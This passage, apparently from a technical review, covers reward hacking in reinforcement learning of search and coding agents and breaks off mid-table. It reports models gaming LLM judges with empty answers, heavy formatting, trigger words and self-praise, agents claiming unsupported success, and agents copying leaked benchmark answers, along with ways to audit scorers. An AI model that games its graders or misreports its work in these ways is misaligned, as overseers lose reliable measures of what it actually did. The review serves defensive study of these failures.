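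Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that included the added examples, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. An accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems, where fewer other attempts earned a reward. This is a concern for browsing agents because developers choose questions that the agent usually gets wrong.

In the three runs without added examples, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. In six other runs, the empty answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the imitation examples, and the model exploited the judge in all six. The habits an agent picks up during imitation therefore matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which 1.2% of the imitation examples contained cheating. Two of the six models trained on those examples began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

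Blocking a known exploit may not help for long. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues made the scorer reject the kind of answer the model had first exploited. The model exploited a different kind, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

Short training runs may give some protection against exploitation. In the main runs, each kind of answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before the exploitation became visible. In the summary example, summaries would earn only about 77 rewards in a browsing run of 12,800 attempts if they stayed at 1% of answers. The number of rewards before exploitation becomes visible could be very different for a larger model or a higher learning rate.

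### Why some exploits cause a plateau and others a collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker that was otherwise always right. Their models had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, and before training they got about 20% of the problems right. In one set of experiments, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy for two of these trigger words:

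| Trigger word | Accuracy after training | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | Correct working |
| "Certainly" | 64.3% | The word, followed by mostly correct working |
| "python" | 0.6% | Program code that it could not run, then an arbitrary number |

The model could write "Certainly" and still work out the answer. But once every attempt contained the word, all attempts got the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the model also learned a way of answering that usually went with the word, and this way of answering replaced the working that led to correct answers.

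Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate the advantage that each attempt would have with a perfect scorer, then average it over the attempts that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those attempts are right more often than the others. The researchers tested many three-token phrases as triggers and found four typical outcomes:

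| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare before training | Spreads along with correct answers, then plateau | Dies out |

The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to a low conditional advantage. A nonsense answer with such a trigger would score 0.5 on average, so honest attempts score higher once the model is right more than half the time.

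A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a worse model. In another experiment, one checker accepted numbers slightly above or below the correct answer, and a second accepted them on only one side. The second checker rewarded half the range of wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, especially the larger one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

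Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. For a browsing agent, the equivalent might be to use a much better judge on some of the training steps.

### A formatting style that GPT-4o accepted

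The best-documented accidental case comes from *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026). Su trained four models with four reward mixtures each, and one of the 16 runs went wrong. In that run, Qwen3-4B answered HotpotQA questions from memory, without browsing or searching. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, using the long SimpleQA prompt described earlier.

Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of HotpotQA responses that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 30% to about 95%. The share rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, which was not used in training. Su then checked samples of 150 responses for the reference answer or its main words.

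| Model | Test | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contained the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 16.0% |

Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted only 31.3% of this SimpleQA sample when the training curve reached about 95%. Looking for the reference's words can also miss a correct paraphrase, so the test is rough. But on SimpleQA, 85% of the trained model's accepted responses failed it, compared with 12% before training, and paraphrasing is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

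The judge's grades were mostly consistent. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA responses five times, the model accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them each time. Across the two tests, 95% to 97% of responses got the same grade in all five rounds, so averaging several of this judge's verdicts would have corrected very few of its mistakes.

The trained model learned to write longer, heavily formatted responses. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings (at most 22% in the other runs) and 55% had an invented section of background information (at most 13% in the other runs). To test whether the formatting mattered, Su had language models add structure to existing responses without changing the answers, and then had GPT-4o grade them again. The table shows the change in the share marked correct, in percentage points.

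| Model | Test | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | +12.0 | +17.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | +7.3 | +12.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | +12.7 | +15.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | −4.0 | −5.3 |

The other models gained in every test. The model that had exploited the judge lost slightly in three of its four tests, as you would expect if it had already learned a style close to the one the judge scores highest. Its gain of 10.0 points in the fourth test doesn't fit this explanation.

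The reformatting models may also have added correct information. Su told them not to change the answers but doesn't report how many responses contained the reference answer after reformatting. GPT-5 probably knows more of the answers than GPT-4o, so the larger gains from its reformatting could partly come from added information. The test is good evidence that GPT-4o rewards formatting, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

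Su then switched to a five-line prompt that has the judge decide only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and removed the randomness from the judge's output. The problem did not come back in many later runs. This is encouraging, but the old prompt had caused trouble in only one of 16 runs. If the new prompt were equally risky, the chance of seeing no problem would fall below 5% only after about 47 runs, and Su doesn't say how many there were.

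A browsing agent may be less likely to learn this style because searching helps it find correct answers, so its honest attempts score higher. A short final answer also leaves little room for headings or invented background.

### Collapse onto nearly empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a more extreme failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge to compare its responses with the references. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were the same short opening phrase with no answer after it. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

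Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, using questions from five datasets. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accepts empty responses, average | Accepts empty responses, worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
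| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with extra examples of empty responses | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B judges ordinary responses almost as well as GPT-4o, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. VSearcher also uses Qwen2.5-72B to score its attempts. The model could behave differently with another prompt, but a developer would need to test it on empty answers to find out.

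One possible explanation is that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Tests that removed the question from the prompt support this. On questions from many school and university subjects, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses fell from 51.4% to 4.9%. On another general reasoning dataset, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. But judges for browsing agents often need the question, for example to match "Autocrat" with "one person".

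Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts was unreliable. This method lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

This kind of collapse can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics ten times. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

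### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues retrained their last two judges, one on 160,000 labelled examples of ordinary judging and the other on those examples plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The ordinary examples lowered the average acceptance rate for empty responses from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the cut-off responses lowered it to 0.1%. The cut-off responses mattered more for the worst case. These figures come from testing the judges on fixed responses, not from training a model against them.

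Li and colleagues retrained a judge on exploits they had found and then used it as the reward in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs. Across two datasets, the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found inputs that these judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

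A judge can also learn during the agent's training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* reports that WebRL trains its judge on the current agent's attempts, so the judge's training data includes new behaviors as they develop. Those attempts still need correct labels, or the judge will learn to accept exploits.

*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* (2026) gets its labels from trusted demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, it trains the judge to score the recorded action above the one the agent would have taken. An attempt's overall score is at or near the score of its worst step, so a convincing ending can't make up for a serious mistake. The judge had state-of-the-art precision on *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, but that benchmark also tests judges on fixed attempts. The method could also penalize an agent for a good action that differs from the demonstration.

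### Which biases change a trained model

Researchers have found many biases in LLM judges by testing them on fixed answers. An agent trained with such a judge won't necessarily learn to exploit a given bias, because it may never produce the feature the judge favors or may get more reward by answering correctly.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time in a rubric judge by adding 0.5 to the score whenever a response had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with this judge on either general instructions or medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It never exploited the format bias on medical questions or the blessing bias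 on general instructions, probably because it rarely produced those features in those runs.

Biases towards features that often appeared in good responses tended to take hold earlier. The exploitation also reduced what the model gained from training, and sometimes left it worse than when it started:

| | Instruction-following test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
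| Trained with the word bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with the self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Trained with the format bias | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Trained with the blessing bias | Not exploited | 43.2 |

On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, some of these models did as well as the one trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge favors some of the same features.

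The planted bonus is large, while a real judge's preferences are usually weaker and harder to separate. Evidence for the biases developers worry about most is uneven.

**Length.** Judges often prefer longer answers in tests on fixed responses. Wang and colleagues cite training runs with rubric judges in which this bias caused reward hacking. Several biases usually act together in such runs. Su's model, for example, wrote longer responses, but its formatting changed at the same time, so the effect of length alone is unclear.

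**Formatting and wording.** Su's case is the strongest evidence that a judge's natural preference for formatting can change a trained model, although it happened in a single run. Wording can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a self-improving agent raised its score by imitating its judge's phrasing, while its precision at finding defects didn't change. That agent may not have used reinforcement learning.

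**Confident tone.** The self-praise runs show that a model can learn to praise its own work if the judge rewards it, and Wang and colleagues also cite reports of self-praise and flattery in ordinary training. For browsing agents, the evidence comes from fixed attempts, such as one in which the agent failed to apply a search filter but convinced its judge that it had succeeded. Nobody has isolated the effect of confident claims on a browsing agent's training.

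**The judge's own model family.** A constant preference for the judge's own model family should do little harm within a training group, because all the attempts come from the same model and gain equally. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly distinguishes a fixed bias, which shifts a judge's scores by a constant, from reward hacking, which makes them drift away from a stronger judge's scores over time. A family preference could still affect training if some attempts sound more like the judge's family than others, since the agent could learn to imitate that style. It could also distort test results when a judge compares agents built on different models. *Double-Helix Co-Training* warns that judges can favour fluent model-generated behaviour in general, but it does not isolate the effect of this broader bias on training.

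## Correct answers reached by guesses, shortcuts or leaked answers

A scorer can compare every answer perfectly with a sound reference and still reward bad research. The agent may have guessed the answer, checked only some of the clues, or found the question and its answer posted online. Because the answer is right, these cases are not false positives, and J can still be 1.

### Two routes to the same answer

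The revised lighthouse question has four clues: the decade, the engineer whose bridge collapsed, the museum in a former cannery and the keeper who became a novelist. The engineer and museum clues together narrow the answer to Carrow Light or Pell Light, so an agent that stops there and guesses is right half the time.

Suppose four of eight attempts guess like this, and two of them pick Carrow Light. The other four try to check every clue; two confirm Carrow Light, and two hit the length limit and score 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so the four correct attempts each have an advantage of +0.5 and the rest have −0.5. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a full check. Guessing and checking also have the same average reward, so if the thorough attempts hit the limit slightly more often, training would favour guessing.

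The habit does its damage on other questions. If two clues leave ten candidates, guessing works one time in ten.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A question leads from a charity, through a city that was once a capital, to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained on outcome reward alone identified the road from the last few clues and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It never identified the city, Kingston, and its reasoning mentioned Ottawa as a possibility. On a harder question about two married spies, the same agent couldn't find the couple and wrongly guessed that an Australian journalist they knew was American.

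### How much agents rely on what they find

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without any tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents searched, more than half of their queries came from their own reasoning rather than from earlier results. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

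The researchers then took a fixed collection of documents and removed every one that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2% accuracy when searching the rest, compared with 26.1% with no tools. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign that agents search mainly to confirm their guesses. The lower score could also partly reflect good behaviour, since an agent loses points if it drops a correct answer it can't support. Guessing first is fine if the agent then checks the guess against every clue.

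In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether an agent's reasoning after each search used the results. Search-R1 passed this test only 56% of the time on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, two versions of Search-R1 had nearly the same exact-match score (0.480 and 0.488), even though one passed the test 68.5% of the time and the other 24.1%. The second version may have written less down, since its answers appeared in its last piece of reasoning only 3.2% of the time.

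### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

Zhang and colleagues add a reward for evidence. Before training, a language model splits each question into statements that each need only one step to check, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. The lighthouse question might become:

> 1. E0 was first lit in the 1890s.
> 2. E1 designed E0.
> 3. E1 designed a railway bridge that later collapsed.
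> 4. The original lens from E0 is in E2.
> 5. E2 is in a former fish cannery.
> 6. E3, a keeper at E0, became a prize-winning novelist.

The agent has to finish with an explanation that cites web pages, as well as a short answer. A statement counts if it passes three checks:

- **Names.** A judge looks in the explanation for the name of everything the statement mentions. The names don't have to match those the question writer had in mind.
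- **Support.** The judge reads what the agent saw on the pages it cited and decides whether this fully supports the statement.
- **Connection.** Code checks that other supported statements link this one to the final answer. If the agent names an engineer whose bridge collapsed but can't show that she designed the lighthouse, statement 3 doesn't count.

If c is the share of statements that count, and c_max is the highest share in the group, the reward is:

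correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × c / c_max)

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if not. In the lighthouse group, the two full checks score 1. The two lucky guesses can support statements 2 to 5, so they score 0.7 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.9. The advantages are +0.525 for a full check and +0.425 for a lucky guess, so training still encourages the guess, but slightly less than the full check. The evidence matters more when every attempt is right, because the scores then differ only slightly and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences.

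Wrong answers get no reward for evidence, because a wrong answer can still have plenty of evidence behind it. Pell Light, for example, fits five of the six statements. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, with four giving a well-cited case for Pell Light and four hitting the length limit. If evidence counted for wrong answers, the first four would score 0.3 and the others 0. After subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the Pell Light attempts would each have an advantage of +1. Zhang and colleagues' smaller agent averaged 30.3 on four search benchmarks before reinforcement learning. After training, it averaged 27.1 when all attempts could get the evidence reward and 36.6 when only correct ones could.

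The table shows averages over the same benchmarks for agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained the agents with a context window of 64,000 tokens and tested them with windows of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Agent | 4B, 64,000 | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| After training on outcome alone | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
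| After training on outcome and evidence | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, outcome training left both agents slightly worse than before. They had learned to stop early and made fewer tool calls as training went on, while the agents also rewarded for evidence made more. The test judge only compared answers with references, so the evidence-rewarded agents' gain didn't come from being graded on the citations they had learned to write. Some of it may come from searching for longer, though, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with a simple reward for extra searches.

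Even the improved agent left about half of the statements unsupported. On BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger agent answered correctly, with about ten statements per question, an average of 4.5 statements counted as supported after imitation, 4.0 after outcome training and 5.2 after training with the evidence reward.

### Tool calls whose results go unused

An agent can also run sensible searches and ignore what comes back. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They retrained DeepResearcher with an additional source of information, using its usual rewards for format and correct answers, and tracked how evenly it used its tools:

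evenness = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. The value fell during training, and the final agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. This is weak evidence by itself, because short search summaries may be enough to answer many questions.

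In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text that a tool returned with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next check. The researchers print one such step and call the pattern consistent, but they don't say how often it happened.

Their own agent has to state after every tool call whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will use. Its reward is the average of three scores:

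- **Citations.** Each step earns +1 if the statement is consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 if not. The score is the average over all steps.
- **Sensitivity.** The system picks a step with valid citations and swaps the cited passages for unrelated text. If the model's probability of "helpful" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. If the agent had called the result unhelpful, the system inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
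- **Answer.** Early in training, this is mostly a judge's view of whether the cited passages support the answer. As accuracy improves, it shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

The sensitivity score tests how the agent labels a passage, not whether its final answer would change. An agent could learn to label passages well and still answer from memory.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, this one also rewards evidence for wrong answers. Late in training, a wrong answer with valid citations and a sensitivity score of 0.6 would get (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53, while a correct answer with only invalid citations would get (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.

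The agent still averaged 67.4 on seven question-answering datasets graded by a language model, compared with 60.2 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. Some of that lead may come from its initial training on examples written by GPT-5, although it scored only 41.9 after that training alone. Adding a useless tool lowered the agent's score on one set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8. Removing the support score made training unstable and often caused it to collapse.

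### Answers posted online

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on public websites, where a browsing agent can find them. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A web address that suggests a dataset or exam site | A list of sites and words to look for in addresses |
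| Question context | The question's wording or source, without the answer | The longest run of text shared with the question, as a share of the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | A language model that reads the retrieved text |

The detector for explicit answers is fairly reliable. On a sample of 160 human-labelled questions, everything it flagged was a real leak, and it found 83% of the leaks. A metadata-level flag is much weaker evidence of a leak, because the list of terms that triggers it includes common words such as "question" and "test". On two of the six medical benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch did worse on questions that triggered this flag.

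The agent found explicit answers to between 0.9% and 24.3% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The share was highest on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, where the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaks raised its MedMCQA score by about 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was inflated by up to 4 points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions without a suspicious web address (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could come from weaker hints, or the questions with suspicious addresses could have been easier.

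A high leak rate can have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents on a sealed collection of pages but didn't test whether blocking pages helps. Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). On Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, three Perplexity agents found copies of about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by about 15%, which lowers the score on the whole benchmark by at most half a percentage point. Copies can exist elsewhere, so blocking one site isn't enough.

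Pang and colleagues block known dataset pages, web addresses that contain benchmark names, and searches for those names. They also stop agents from reading local answer files. They tested five open agents and counted an attempt as leaked only if the retrieved text closely matched the question.

| Agent | Leaked attempts | Accuracy on these, before / after blocking | Drop in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
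| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% / 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% / 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% / 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% / 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% / 51.9% | 0.5 points |

After blocking, Agents-A1's score fell from 63.4% to 58.3% and Apodex-mini's only from 64.2% to 64.1%, so leaks can hide a real gap between agents. Blocking may also remove useful pages, such as GitHub repositories, which could explain part of the drop.

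### Leaks during training

These studies all measured leaks during tests. A leak in training could do more harm, because the agent would learn from the reward to look for answer keys.

The best figures come from coding agents, which can sometimes find the official fix for a bug in a project's history or in leftover files. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, 12.33% of attempts on one set of coding tasks copied leaked solutions, and these made up 42.84% of the rewarded attempts. Attempts that copied a leaked solution were therefore about five times as likely to be rewarded as the others.

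For browsing agents, the risk of finding leaked answers depends on the questions and on what the agent can search. Newly generated questions have no posted answers until their developers release them. An agent that searches a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia can't reach an answer key on another site. Wan and colleagues' agent is more exposed because it searches the live web and half of its questions come from well-known public datasets. Zhang and colleagues also combined live search with a public dataset. It is unknown whether either agent found leaked answers.

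Developers of coding agents have several defences against leaked answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate agent that searches the tasks for leaks before training, and it found many that the developers' clean-up had missed. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes scanning whole trajectories for signs that the agent fetched the solution, and scoring confirmed cases 0. Scanning is easier with code, where downloading the official fix is clearly off limits. A browsing agent is supposed to look for answers online, so the scan has to distinguish a page about the lighthouse from a page that reproduces the question. Pang and colleagues' filter could also run during training.

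The evidence reward gives some protection against leaked answers. A page that lists only the question and the answer "Carrow Light" doesn't name the engineer, the museum or the novelist, so at most statement 1 could count. But an attempt that copies the answer from that page would still earn most of the reward for a correct answer, and a posted solution with all the steps would get around the check.

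### What evidence checks cost

Zhang and colleagues' training run has about 54,000 attempts. A judge that only compares answers needs up to one call per attempt. The evidence checks add two more, one of which includes long passages from web pages. Checking only the correct attempts would avoid most of these extra calls on hard questions, where few attempts are correct. The formula would have to change slightly, because c_max currently includes wrong attempts.

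More checks also mean more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed the judge's decisions on 164 statements and agreed with 95.1% of them. If a question has ten statements and errors are independent, the judge makes at least one mistake on about 40% of attempts. One mistake changes the reward by about 0.03, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the effect. Suppose all eight attempts are correct and fully supported, and the judge wrongly rejects one statement in one of them. That attempt scores 0.97 and the others score 1, so its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in the group. Without the division, its advantage would be −0.026.

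The hand review covered ten attempts by the agent before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the trained agent had learned to exploit the judge. There are signs that agents learn to do this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the connection check, the agent learned to satisfy statements with people and places unrelated to its answer, and its average fell from 36.6 to 31.9. They also count at most 20 cited pages, so that the agent can't pass by citing every page it has seen.

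One attempt that the paper presents as fully solved has a subtler problem. According to one clue in the question about the spies, the husband gave himself away to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent found a page about an old acquaintance recognising him in Shanghai, noted in its reasoning that this differed from the clue, and cited the page anyway.

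## Checking the scorer before and during training

Published accuracy figures describe how a scorer did on other agents' attempts. A developer needs to know how often it errs on the agent in training, and whether that changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and naming a separate grader for evaluation. A procedure based on that advice has five steps:

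1. Choose a scorer that suits the task. Short factual answers usually call for an exact match followed by a judge with a reference, and tasks on live websites for a judge that sees the trajectory.
2. Collect attempts by the agent that training will start from, and have people label a random sample as right or wrong.
3. Estimate the false-positive and false-negative rates from the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new attempts as the agent changes.
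5. Measure progress with an evaluator that has no part in the reward.

Human labelers should label each attempt before they see the scorer's verdict, because a confident explanation can change their minds. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded check of this kind on the judge for an agent that searches with images and text. The judge and the human labelers agreed on 97 of 100 cases, but the sample mixed answer scoring with labels for unnecessary tool calls, so the 97% doesn't give an error rate for the reward.

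*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a larger check, on one model's attempts at 500 computer tasks. Experts agreed with a judge built like WebJudge 90.0% of the time and with a judge that votes several times 76.6%. The experts were double-checking existing verdicts, so both figures may be too high.

### Planting mistakes before training

Some faults can be found without any labelling. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had coding models write 603 checking programs for office tasks such as financial reports. Every program gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the programs failed the changed document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 took off between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the error affected only one of many weighted items. Shi and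 colleagues recommend a hard gate, which fails the whole document if its main figure is wrong.

They also gave an LLM judge a perfect financial memo, and the judge scored it 0.5 because the software that prepared its input had left out the charts. Once a vision model read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. A judge for browsing agents could have the same problem if it receives a page's text without its images.

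For the lighthouse question, a developer could submit to the scorer the reference, a correct paraphrase, "Pell Light", both names together, an empty answer and a paragraph that claims success without naming anything. An impossible task is also useful, since any claim to have completed it is false. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a test suite that accidentally included one. Agents that had read the stored answers passed all 47 cases, including the impossible one. In a clean environment without tools, the same skill scored 68.1%.

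A planted answer that fools the judge matters more if the agent already writes answers like it. Lyu and colleagues measured this by sampling 4,000 responses before training, about 5% as many as a full run generates. The expected number of rewards per step for a pattern is its frequency times the judge's acceptance rate times the number of attempts per step. If 2% of 512 attempts make an empty claim of success and the judge accepts 30% of them, that is about three rewards per step.

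In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step of 256 attempts took over. In later runs, patterns that started between 0.89 and 1.46 also spread, after the model had already learned to exploit something else. The threshold comes from a small mathematics model, so it may not apply to a browsing agent. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

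### A worked audit

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts and the scorer rewards 200. People check 100 of the rewarded attempts and find 15 wrong. They also check 100 of the rejected attempts and find 4 correct.

| | Rewarded | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Checked by hand | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Scorer's mistakes found | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Estimated correct attempts | 170 | 32 | 202 |
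| Estimated wrong attempts | 30 | 768 | 798 |

Each rewarded attempt in the sample stands for two attempts, and each rejected one stands for eight. The estimates are:

- **False-positive rate:** 30/798 = 3.8%
- **False-negative rate:** 32/202 = 15.8%
- **J:** 1 − 0.038 − 0.158 = 0.80

Without the weights, the 200 labels would give a false-positive rate of 13.5% and a false-negative rate of 4.5%, wrongly suggesting that the scorer's main weakness is false positives rather than false negatives.

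The estimates are uncertain, especially for false negatives. The 95% ranges are roughly 2.4% to 5.7% for the false-positive rate, 7% to 32% for the false-negative rate and 0.64 to 0.90 for J. The false-negative range is wide because it depends on four correct answers found among the rejected attempts, each representing eight. If people checked 300 rejected attempts and found 12 correct, the range would narrow to about 10% to 24%.

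These ranges assume that errors are independent across attempts. If errors on eight attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.53, as in the rule-based example that Gupta and Joshi report, the eight attempts give about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Sampling one attempt per question avoids this correlation.

Checking only the rewarded attempts would find about 30 of the scorer's 62 mistakes. A developer who then assumed that every rejection was right would estimate J at 0.96. Shi and colleagues' comparison of checking programs with a judge has the same gap. The two agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed, but this figure doesn't cover the items that the judge failed.

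A high overall agreement rate can also hide the problem. Here the scorer agrees with people on about 94% of attempts, even though 15% of its rewards go to wrong answers. A scorer that rejected every answer would agree with people on 80% of attempts.

### Repeating the audit as the agent changes

With known error rates, a developer can estimate the agent's true success rate from the share of attempts that the scorer rewards. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of customer-transaction agents, recommends a standard formula for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

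true success rate = (share rewarded − false-positive rate) / J

For the audit, the formula gives a success rate of (0.20 − 0.038)/0.80, or about 20%. Suppose the scorer rewards 40% of attempts later in training. With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 45%. If the false-positive rate has risen to 15%, the true success rate is 36%.

Such increases do happen. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, although that test didn't involve training. In a training experiment on medical questions, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

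Each audit needs attempts that the developer hasn't already used to improve the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Choosing an independent evaluator

The evaluator that measures progress should come from a different model family from both the agent and the training judge. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a test of this in which GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to tell a small model's correct programs from wrong ones that had passed incomplete tests. Given one of each, GPT-5.6 would rank the correct program higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. Both were much worse at spotting their own wrong programs, although those may have been harder to judge.

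Even a separate evaluator can share the training judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to get high scores from judges trained to reason. Their answers also got undeserved high scores from the stronger judge used to measure progress. The models reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test. A developer therefore still needs to label some answers by hand at the end of training.

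### Warning signs during training

Full audits are too slow to run at every step, but a developer can track some simple measurements between them.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
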